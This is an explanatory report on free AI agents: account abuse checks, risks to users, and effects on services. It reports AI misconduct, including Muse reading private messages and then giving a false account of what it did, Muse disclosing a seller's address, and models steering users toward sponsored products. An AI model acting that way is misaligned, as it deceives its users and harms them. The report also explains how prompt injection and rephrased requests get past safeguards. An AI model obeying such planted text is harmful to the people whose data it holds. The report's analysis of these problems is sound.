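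Several test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the researchers had disabled the safeguards against hacking, so the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching for attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, like the access of an intruder who already had a foothold. But the models had no internet access, and the institute regards the results as a minimum estimate of their abilities.

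The test shows that the cost of inference would be a weak barrier if the safeguards failed, since $168 is trivial compared with a large ransom. Whether the service would carry out an attack therefore matters more than whether it is free. The test doesn't show that a member of the public could use ChatGPT to break into a real company.

OpenAI's safeguards have improved, but some requests still get through. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and one successful request is far from a complete intrusion. But persistence helps an attacker, and duplicate accounts let someone keep trying after a ban.

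### Phone numbers and payment cards

Because opening an account takes some effort or money, a free attempt isn't completely free. If an account costs *A* to open and the provider closes it after *N* attempts, then

*c* = *A*/*N*

A provider can deter bulk misuse by making accounts more expensive to open or by closing abusive ones sooner, and the effects multiply if it does both.

Requiring a code sent by text message stops people from casually opening ten accounts. The check is easy for most honest users, though family members who share a phone may need help. But criminals can rent phone numbers. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that passing a text-message check for a fake account cost an average of 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. The table applies those prices to the $500 rental scam, ignoring the expected penalty.

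| Phone check | Attempts before closure | Cost per attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price | 1,000 | $0.00026 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| US price | 10 | $0.026 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Japanese price | 1,000 | $0.0049 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Japanese price | 10 | $0.49 | 1 in 1,000 |

At the US price, even closing an account after ten attempts would not stop a scammer who fools one person in 10,000, though it would at the Japanese price.

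Payment cards are harder to obtain in bulk. GitLab (2021) checked cards by authorising one dollar without charging it, then gave users 400 free minutes of machine time a month. Users who refused to provide a card could still run jobs on their own computers. GitLab admitted that it would "never fully solve platform abuse" but expected each barrier to make abuse more expensive.

Card checks fail when the card is stolen or fake. Unit 42 found unpaid bills of up to $190 on accounts that the PURPLEURCHIN group had opened, apparently with such cards. Card checks also exclude people without a bank account. The World Bank estimated that 1.3 billion adults had no account with a bank or mobile money provider in 2024, and many people with an account don't have a card that works online.

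### Identity documents and age checks

A provider can ask for a passport or identity card and compare its photograph with a live image of the user. This makes duplicate accounts harder to open and raises *q*, because the police may be able to find the person behind an account. The check fails against a convincing forgery, a stolen identity or someone who takes a small payment to open an account for a criminal.

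Identity document checks burden honest users much more than phone codes do. Some don't have the right documents, and the rest have to trust the provider and its contractors to keep copies safe. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Users had submitted many of these to appeal against decisions about their age.

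Age checks are meant only to keep children off services for adults, such as Muse, and don't stop adult scammers. A provider can estimate age from a face instead of asking for documents, but a 2024 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST found that even a leading program was wrong by about three years on average. That isn't accurate enough to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. If the provider sets a higher cut-off to keep children out, many young adults have to show a document, and a parent or older friend can still open an account for a child.

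### Proving that someone is a distinct person

To enforce a quota for each person, a provider needs to know only that each account holder is a real person with no other account. World, the project behind the cryptocurrency described earlier, checks this by scanning people's irises. The scan could help people without identity documents, but they need to reach a scanner and be willing to use it. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete biometric data it had collected there, partly because it had offered cryptocurrency in return for people's consent.

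*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more private design. A trusted organisation, such as a government, gives each person at most one digital credential. Cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name, and prevents websites from linking that person's accounts.

Limiting each person to one credential would stop someone from claiming 1,000 free quotas, but not from using a single quota for fraud. People could also rent out their credentials, and someone who never uses an agent would lose little by doing so for $5 a month. The check therefore works best when the free allowance is worth less than the trouble of renting a credential. Universal basic compute would be especially vulnerable because its large allowance would attract more renters.

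### Quotas that grow with an account's record

New accounts can start with a small allowance that increases after some weeks of ordinary use. This makes duplicate accounts less useful without requiring users to prove anything.

Suppose a reseller runs 20,000 free accounts, about as many as in the network Anthropic found, and uses Muse's full allowance on each. The tokens would be worth $2.1 million a month at Meta's standard price. If customers paid a tenth of that, the reseller would take in $212,000 a month. Passing the US phone checks for all 20,000 accounts would cost $5,200.

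If new accounts instead started with 12 million tokens a month, the amount the light user in the earlier example uses, the reseller would need about 720,000 accounts to get the same number of tokens. The phone checks would cost $187,000, leaving little profit after other expenses. Most light users would not notice the lower limit.

A growing quota is hardest on honest people with urgent work, such as someone who has just lost a job and needs to send dozens of applications. A provider could offer them a larger allowance if they pass another check. Criminals can still get around the quota by opening accounts early and waiting, or by buying old ones. AI for All could not adopt such a quota without breaking its promise of unlimited use.

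### Monitoring what accounts do

Monitoring can detect misuse by people who have passed every entry check. It is particularly useful against duplicate accounts because it can reveal patterns across requests that may look harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

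Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest people if criminals are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 users of a service with ten million users is a criminal, and the detector catches 99% of criminals but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 criminals and about 100,000 honest users. Closing all the flagged accounts would therefore be a poor policy, especially if free users had no way to appeal.

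OpenAI uses a milder response for users it flags as potentially high risk. It has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of their requests that could serve good or bad purposes. People flagged by mistake can still book a train, but those who work in security may lose useful help.

Monitoring also means software, and sometimes employees, examine private conversations, and it doesn't catch everything. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude refused to produce a report for a user linked to Chinese security services. After the user rephrased the request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

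### Trusted access for security and biology

Under trusted access, a provider offers risky capabilities only to people it has vetted. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk hacking help, and offers a more permissive version to approved security workers through its Daybreak programme. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI still monitors how these workers use it.

This lets defenders test their own systems without giving the same help to everyone. It disadvantages people who do legitimate work but lack a recognised employer, such as independent researchers, students and volunteers who maintain open-source software, though their systems may be the ones that need help.

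A good reputation can mislead vetters, so a programme that accepts rewards for reporting security flaws as proof of good faith could admit an extortionist. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which make DNA to order, already screen both the genetic sequence and the customer. An AI company could likewise ask for evidence of a laboratory, a supervisor and safety approval before answering detailed questions about dangerous viruses. These checks would keep out most people with no scientific reason to ask, but they can't exclude every insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

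Like staged releases, these restrictions work only until open models catch up. According to The Decoder, open models are about seven months behind the leading closed ones on an earlier simulated network attack.

### Identifying large cloud customers

Some proposals move the check from the AI company to the company that rents out the chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests checks on customers who use enough compute to develop the most advanced models.

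Such a threshold would spare nearly all individuals, and large customers are mostly companies that already sign contracts and pay invoices. It could help a government find someone training a dangerous model or running an open one on thousands of chips. But a customer might avoid it by splitting the work across several cloud companies or renting through a reseller, so the companies would have to share information.

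It would do little about the misuse of free agents. The median successful run in the Zero Energy test cost $168, far too little to mark anyone as a large customer. A scammer with thousands of free accounts may not rent any chips. In that case, the cloud company's customer is the AI provider, whose identity it already knows.

### Who gets shut out

Strict identity checks are most likely to exclude the people free access is supposed to help, while a wealthy professional with a passport, a phone contract and bank cards can pass every check in minutes. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. A homeless person whose card has expired or a refugee waiting for papers may also struggle to prove who they are.

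The benefit of a check depends on how much harm each duplicate account can do. Suppose one million honest people and 20,000 duplicates apply for a free agent, and a document check stops 95% of the duplicates but also 5% of the honest people. It blocks 19,000 duplicates and 50,000 honest people. If each duplicate would have used $106 of tokens a month, the check saves about $2 million a month, or $40 for each honest person it excludes. With the smaller starting quota, each duplicate would use only $2.95 of tokens, and the saving falls to $1.12 per excluded person.

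That comparison covers only the provider's costs. If scammers also used each duplicate account to take $500 a month from victims, blocking the duplicates would prevent another $9.5 million in losses, or $190 per excluded person, which could justify a stricter check. Providers have a reason to give this harm too little weight, because the victims are often not their customers.

Identity checks also end anonymity. People ask AI about debts, illnesses and violent partners, and might not if the provider knew their legal name. Activists face a greater danger. Anthropic's September report describes operations linked to Chinese and Iranian authorities that used AI to profile dissidents and religious minorities abroad. A database connecting people's names to everything they had asked an agent would be very useful to such operations. Anonymity matters less for an agent that books flights or reads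 email, since it needs its user's name to do so.

From 2007, South Korea's real-name rule required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. This experience is a warning for AI for All, whose records could reveal much more about people than their comments do.

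Providers can avoid much of this conflict by matching the check to what the user wants to do. A phone code could be enough for a small allowance and low-risk tools, while sending messages to hundreds of strangers or running agents around the clock would require stronger proof. People without a phone or documents could get an account through a librarian or social worker, who would confirm that they exist and haven't already received one. This would need staff, some of whom might make mistakes or take bribes, but the AI company would not have to keep a copy of anyone's passport.

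## Risks to the person who uses a free agent

Account checks mainly protect other people from an agent's user. The user also needs protection, because an agent with access to their mail and money can cost them far more than they saved on a subscription.

### Mistakes with real accounts

Unlike a chatbot's mistake, an agent's mistake can do damage without a person acting on it. One user asked Meta's Muse agent to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* reports that the agent agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the user's home address. The buyer drove for half an hour and left with nothing, because Muse never told the user that anyone had come.

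The best model in *ClawBench* finished a third of its everyday tasks, but that figure is a poor measure of damage. *ClawBench* counts a task as failed whether the agent gets stuck on a form, which wastes some time, or books the wrong date, which costs money.

An agent that succeeds once may fail when its user makes the same request again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

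Even rare mistakes add up for a regular user. If 2% of errands end in a harmful mistake, someone who delegates ten errands a month has an 18% chance of at least one such mistake in a month and a 91% chance over a year. At a rate of 0.2%, the yearly chance falls to 21%. If each mistake costs $50 on average, mistakes at the 2% rate cost the user $120 a year, more than three times what the same errands would cost at Meta's standard price for inference. These rates are assumptions, because published tests rarely separate harmful mistakes from harmless failures. Providers could inform their users by publishing the rate of harmful mistakes.

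### When outside text redirects the agent

Prompt injection is text planted in a page or message that an agent wrongly treats as its user's instructions. It works because a model receives the user's request, the web page and its own notes as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, but nothing in the sequence enforces this. An agent comparing hotels might therefore follow a command planted in a review and send the traveller's booking details to a stranger.

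The user may never find out about such an attack. Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in attacking agents this way. The team includes staff of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US and British government AI institutes. Participants had to make an agent take a harmful action without leaving any sign of it in its final reply. Of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. At least some attempts succeeded against every model. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

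These are rates per attempt by people trying hard to win, so they don't mean that one web page in 30 will hijack an agent. Most pages contain no attack. But millions of free users share one model, so an attacker who finds a text that works may be able to reuse it on other people's agents until the provider finds a defence.

Defences against prompt injection have improved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut a persistent simulated attacker's success rate to about 1% when Claude Opus 4.5 used a browser, though it still called this a meaningful risk. Meta also tests its models for such attacks, and Mathrubhumi reports that some got past Muse's guardrails in pre-launch tests.

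### What an agent has to see

An agent needs access to a user's booking to move a flight, and to their calendar to find a free evening. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendars, finances, health and fitness data and smart home apps among the connections Muse may need. Together these cover much more of a person's life than Facebook and Instagram do. A user who refuses these connections is safer, but the agent can do less for them and is closer to a chatbot.

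An agent can leak whatever it can read if it has access to private data, is exposed to text from strangers, and can send information out, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In October 2025 Meta published a similar guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, advising developers to let an agent do at most two of the following without human supervision: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. A personal agent that answers email does all three, so under Meta's rule it needs human supervision or another reliable check.

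An agent can also leak data when nobody is attacking it. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), at the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, designed 12 realistic tasks to study leaks that follow from harmless requests. For instance, an agent asked to tell a landlord the date of a move might forward a whole email thread that mentions the tenant's salary. Blocking prompt injection would not prevent this, because the agent is following its user's request but misjudging what the recipient should see.

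### Who pays for the recommendation

A provider that earns money from shops has a reason to recommend the shops that pay it most. Suppose a kettle costs $50 from a shop that pays no commission and $60 from one that pays 5%. Buying from the second shop costs the user $10 more and earns the provider $3. If the agent buys the kettle by itself, the user may never see the lower price.

Experiments suggest that such steering would work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked about 2,000 people to choose an e-book using either ordinary search or a conversational AI model. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used search, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely more than chance. The share was 61.2% among those whom a model tried to persuade. Most participants noticed no steering, and a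 "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect.

Choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people might resist more when buying a car. But they would have less chance to resist if they had told an agent to handle the purchase.

Models differ in how readily they put a sponsor ahead of the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models instructions that set the company's income against the customer's interest. Most favoured the company in many of these situations. 83% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. These experiments measure how a model behaves when a company tells it to promote something. They are not evidence that any particular provider does so.

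*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents in a simulated online store and found that a "sponsored" tag made them less likely to pick a product, while an endorsement from the store made them more likely to. An agent might therefore protect people from outside sellers' ads but still be influenced by whoever runs the shop or the agent.

Since it introduced advertising, OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will keep conversations private from advertisers. Muse has no ads, but Meta's plan to charge merchants for completed sales creates a similar conflict of interest. US state attorneys general are looking into how AI companies treat their users. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they served OpenAI with a subpoena in June for documents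 on subjects including advertising, consumer data and the company's effects on minors and older people.

### How Meta designed Muse

A company can build protections against several of these risks into a free product, as Meta did with Muse. According to Meta (2026), each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that holds the user's data and that other people's agents can't reach. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet.

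Sentinel compares each of Muse's outgoing actions with the permissions the user has already given. It allows the action if a permission covers it and asks the user if none does. It also treats reading and writing differently and can set a time limit on a permission, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026). Checking actions this way is a sensible defence against prompt injection, because Sentinel can stop a suspicious email without identifying what caused Muse to write it.

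| Protection | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machine | One user's agent reaching another's data | Access by Meta, which is technically possible |
| Sentinel | Actions the user never authorised | Harmful actions that fit a broad permission |
| Approval before emails and purchases | Costly mistakes and scams | Hasty approval by a busy user |
| Hidden passwords and single-use card numbers | Theft of the details themselves | Misuse of an account while Muse is logged in |
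| Record of past and planned actions | Mistakes that nobody notices | Harm done before the user reads the record |
| Adults only | Children opening their own accounts | False ages and shared devices |
| No sharing of conversations with advertising systems | Ads based on what people tell Muse | A later change of policy |

Asking for approval protects users only if they pay attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but anyone who has said yes 50 times in a row is likely to read the next request less closely. Asking less often keeps people alert but lets more actions through unchecked.

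Meta also plans a Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. Encryption wouldn't stop Muse from sending a message to the wrong person, and Meta would find it harder to detect the kinds of fraud it now catches through monitoring.

### What people have found since the launch

In the most serious reports, Muse read things that its users thought it couldn't access. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was texting a podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Aten remembered refusing it access to his messages, and that Muse gave a false account when he asked what it had done.

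*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a Meta employee whom Muse, the company's AI agent, reminded to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never connected to it. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to read notifications, which display incoming messages. Reuters then tested Muse with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. On a Mac, Muse read Signal messages through screenshots and settings that Apple provides for people with disabilities.

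Signal's encryption did not fail in these tests. It protects a message on its way between two phones, but the phone has to show the message in readable form, and an agent that can see the screen or the notifications can read it there. The separate virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the agent gets its access through a permission on the user's own device. Meta says Muse can use other apps only with permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be technically true, but someone who allows notifications so that Muse can remind them about a meeting hasn't knowingly agreed to share their sister's messages. In November, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over what agents can use.

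Other employees wrote that Muse had sent them messages apparently meant for somebody else. In one case it added two bank balances to a chat about fishing weather, though the employee had never discussed banking with it. Meta said many of these messages were hallucinations, details that the model had made up. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. If they were, that would mean Meta had failed to keep users' data separate. Invented balances could still harm a user who relied on them to pay a bill. Meta could find out whether the balances were real by checking its records for an account with those amounts.

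Meta also replied that employees use different versions of Muse from the public (Сизов, 2026, *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*). This is a fair caution about the bank balances, but it is less convincing about Signal, because outside testers reproduced that access. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts about an app with over ten million downloads, which is enough to show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

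A simpler failure exposed chats that users had chosen to share. Muse created a web link for each shared conversation, and opening the link added its address to a searchable dataset of visited addresses. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Claroc found more than 6,800 such links with a single query. The chats included loan applications, bank transactions and income details. *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the researchers also saw internal company documents. The users had meant to show these chats to particular people, and Muse's isolated machines could not protect a conversation once it was on an open web page.

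In November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and other states opened an investigation of Meta's Muse agent. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) says the investigation concerns reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances. Meta has 30 days to answer a formal demand for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. The states have not yet published any findings.

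### Do free users carry more risk?

Free users probably face more mistakes because they often get weaker models. But a weaker model isn't always easier to hijack. Ahmad and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance to prompt injection, so a provider could choose a cheap model that resists attacks well.

Data terms differ less than people might expect. The table uses terms the companies had published by early 2026, except for Muse, for which it uses Meta's launch terms.

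| Service | Free users | People who pay |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Meta can train on their interactions unless they opt out | Meta's announcement makes no separate promise to subscribers |
| ChatGPT | Ads, and training on chats unless they opt out | Plus removes the ads but has the same training rule; business plans exclude training by default |
| Claude | No ads, and a setting that controls training | Individual plans have the same setting; business terms exclude training by default |
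| Gemini for developers | Google can use their text to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it | Google doesn't use their text to improve its products |

Individuals who pay $20 a month often get more use and fewer ads, but no better data terms. Those terms differ more clearly between consumers and businesses, whose lawyers negotiate contracts. Paying does change the terms for developers. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a free Gemini allowance may be giving Google their whole inbox to improve its products, while a paying developer is not.

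When ChatGPT began showing ads, its free users could also turn them off in return for fewer free messages each day. This lets people who can't pay avoid ads, but it leaves them with less use of the agent.

Free users can also recover less when something goes wrong. OpenAI's terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A free user could claim up to $100 and a Plus subscriber up to $240, unless consumer law overrides the limit. Neither amount would cover the cost of a missed long-haul flight. According to Paul, Muse's terms make users responsible for what the agent does.

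Payment doesn't always bring more protection, though. Muse's checkout service, Link, covers lost and damaged goods and offers free returns on eligible purchases, and Meta's announcement doesn't limit this to subscribers. Subscribers can also face larger mistakes, because they give their agents more work and may have features such as phone calls. Someone who delegates 100 errands a month with half the error rate will still have five times as many mistakes as someone who delegates ten.

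### A duty of loyalty

EPIC, a US privacy group, warns in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that an AI agent has no legal duty to act for its user, although the word "agent" can suggest someone who does, such as a lawyer or an estate agent. One proposed remedy is to put the duty on the company. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, argues that companies people trust with their data should not be allowed to use it, or design their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

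In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object to the related idea that companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty. They argue that a company can't be loyal to its users if its business depends on exploiting their attention and data, and that its directors also owe duties to shareholders. In their view, a duty of loyalty would make a harmful business model look respectable, and lawmakers should restrict the business model itself.

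That objection is strongest where revenue that creates a conflict of interest pays for the whole service. It is weaker for a shopping agent, because a narrow version of the duty could be tested. An auditor could give the agent the same request with and without a commission and check whether its choice changed. If the agent recommended the $60 kettle only when the seller paid, the company would have broken the rule. The auditor would need to repeat the test many times, because an agent's choice can vary even when the request is identical, and would need access to the system that sets commissions.

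Equal commissions would remove the incentive to favour one shop over another. But a flat percentage would still reward the agent for picking expensive goods, and even a fixed fee per sale would reward it for recommending purchases to people who should buy nothing. Stricter rules would also reduce the income that supports free access. Whether users would be better off overall depends on how much free access saves them and how much commissions lead them to overpay. A user who saves $3 a month on inference but overpays by $10 on purchases would be better off with a subscription.

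### Limits, data rights and children

It is easier to limit an agent's spending than to ensure that it acts in its user's interest. If the bank or payment service caps the agent at $100 a week, the user cannot lose more than that to a mistake or an attack. A short delay can also help. If an agent waits ten minutes before sending an email, the user has time to cancel it, though the same delay in booking a flight could lose a cheap seat.

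Providers could apply the strictest checks to actions that nobody can undo, such as bank transfers, deletions and disclosures of personal data. Disclosures are easy to overlook because they cost no money at the time, so a spending cap would not have stopped Muse from giving out the keyboard seller's address. But if an agent has to ask before sharing any personal detail, it will interrupt almost every booking, and users may start approving requests without reading them.

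Data rights could let people see what an agent has stored about them, correct it, delete it and keep it out of training. Muse already lets users disconnect services and tell it to forget specific things, but a legal right would be harder for the company to withdraw. Deleting data would still come too late if it had already leaked, and it wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from it. Safer defaults would help more people, since many never open the settings. For example, a provider could leave training on user data and access to notifications off until the user turns them on.

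Meta excludes children from Muse, but child safety experts have still raised concerns about it, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* Buhrmaster reports that a $17 billion settlement with US states over Facebook and Instagram requires Meta to verify users' ages and limit teenagers' screen time. Similar age checks on Muse would burden adults without identity documents. A ban also denies help to a 17-year-old applying to universities. A provider could instead offer teenagers an agent that finds and explains information but can't spend money, contact strangers or store sensitive details, and take no commissions on what it recommends.

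Zuckerberg argues that Meta doesn't need industry-wide safety rules because it already has to earn people's trust and avoid lawsuits. That pressure works for failures people can see. For example, Meta switched off chat sharing once the leak became public. The pressure works less well for failures users don't notice, such as the poor deals in Project Deal or a hidden prompt injection, so outside testing would help most with those.

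## Effects on websites, services and bystanders

An agent that saves its user an hour can take up more than an hour of other people's time, because someone has to answer its phone calls, read its complaints and sort out its bookings. If the agent is free, its user has little reason to consider whether one more call is worth making. Economists call this an externality, meaning an effect on people who had no part in the decision.

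### How a queue grows

Suppose a clinic has one receptionist, who spends five minutes on an average call and can therefore take 12 calls an hour. Six people phone each hour to ask about a treatment. If calls arrive at random and vary in length in the way that queueing models usually assume, the average wait is

*W* = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *s* is the average length of a call and *u* is the share of the receptionist's time that calls take up. With six calls an hour, *u* is 0.5 and the average wait is five minutes.

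Suppose some of a clinic's callers, who would have phoned only that clinic, start using free agents that phone five clinics to compare prices. If the other clinics' customers do the same, each clinic receives five calls for every one of its own callers who switches.

| Callers who use agents | Calls per hour | Receptionist's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
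| 10% | 8.4 | 70% | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes |
| 25% | 12 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The first 10% of callers to switch to AI agents add about seven minutes to the wait, and the next 10% add another 33 minutes. Everyone waits longer, including people who still phone for themselves. An agent can stay on hold for hours at little cost, so people are likely to give up first.

Longer calls have the same effect. If 20% of callers use agents and each agent's call takes six minutes instead of five, the receptionist has no spare time. Even at five minutes a call and $20 an hour, the five clinics together spend $8.33 of staff time on one user's comparison, and at most one of them gets a booking. Publishing their prices could prevent most of these calls, but not calls about changing appointments or disputing bills.

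### Pickle and the services that restricted it

Pickle, the Korean-language rival to Muse, has already put this kind of pressure on services. *Why Koreans love viral AI agent Pickle as Naver and Coupang* (Moon, 2026) reports that Pickle's six-person developer counted about 700,000 users by early December, and that 221,000 people used the agent on 28 November. It is free in Korea, with usage limits. One reviewer credited Pickle with helping her register a business. If one in ten of its daily users delegated a single five-minute call, the people answering would spend more than 1,800 hours a day on those calls, or about 230 eight-hour shifts.

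Some of these calls help nobody. 이 (2026), in *사람이세요?" 묻는 식당 직원…콜센터에선 '기계들의 수다'*, had Pickle phone clinics and restaurants in Seoul. A dermatology clinic asked for a name and number to make a booking, but Pickle withheld them and kept asking for the price. At another clinic, an employee said four people were waiting, using a Korean word that can also mean "minutes". Pickle took this to mean four minutes and replied that it was hardly any wait. The employee tried to correct it, but the call ended without a useful answer.

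Moon reports that Pickle automatically identifies itself as an AI assistant on calls, and that users can't turn this off. Even so, many restaurant employees in 이's test were unsure whether they were talking to a person. Those who realised it was an AI often didn't know how much to tell it. Companies that answer with their own AI save their employees' time, but two systems that misinterpret each other may just repeat themselves.

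South Korea's three mobile operators and Naver have restricted agents' calls to their customer service centres. Agents sometimes repeat questions and delay other customers, according to 안 (2026), in *고객님, AI세요?"⋯통신사, AI에이전트 전화에 어떻게 대응하나 [QnA]*. The companies also can't verify that an account holder authorised the call. Yet SK Telecom and KT both lead groups in the state's AI for All programme, and SK Telecom's planned agent will itself phone shops and public offices. 이데일리's *챗GPT는 아니라던데?" 따지고…'AI 비서' 시켜 무한 전화 민원* (2026) describes people already using AI assistants to phone public offices with complaints over and over.

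The restrictions differ in which agents they block. The table draws on 안 and three other reports: *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping* (Nam, 2026), *State-backed AI agents' access to rail booking raises fair competition concerns* (Nam, 2026) and *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows in S. Korea* (Prokerala). Dots is OpenAI's agent.

| Service | What it restricts | What it still allows |
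|---|---|---|
| Korail, the national railway | Agents that operate its website or app, including Pickle and Dots | The three AI for All groups, through an official connection |
| Naver | Pickle's logins, reviews, blog posts and customer service calls | Purchases through Dots |
| Coupang, a leading online shop | Agents without its written approval | Methods that the company permits |
| Musinsa, a fashion retailer | "Proxy activity through an automated service" | A partnership with OpenAI |
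| SSG.com, a smaller online shop | Agents' contacts with customer service | Orders placed by agents |
| The three mobile operators | Agents' calls about matters that need an identity check | General questions |

Korail has the clearest fairness argument. Tickets for its KTX high-speed trains are hard to get, and more agents don't add seats. An agent that checks for cancellations every few seconds will beat a passenger who looks twice a day. Korail also says that automated use of customers' accounts raises security and privacy concerns.

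Some online shops also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Customers who shop through an agent see fewer ads and leave less data about what they looked at and rejected. That threatens Naver and Coupang, while Gmarket and SSG.com hope that agents will bring them customers who would otherwise start on the bigger sites. Naver and Kakao also plan their own agents (현, 2026, *AI 에이전트에 흔들리는 플랫폼 생태계*), which would compete with the agents they keep out.

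### Amazon against Perplexity

The main court case on whether a website can refuse agents concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction.

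The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity.

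Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The 2026 decision does not change that rule but finds that Perplexity did not access Amazon at all.

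McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left Amazon free to set rules for its customers in its terms of service. In a comment on the article, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could sue Perplexity's users instead, if they are the ones accessing the site.

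On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the decision stayed in place in September. In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The case is back before the trial court, which has not yet decided whether Perplexity broke any law.

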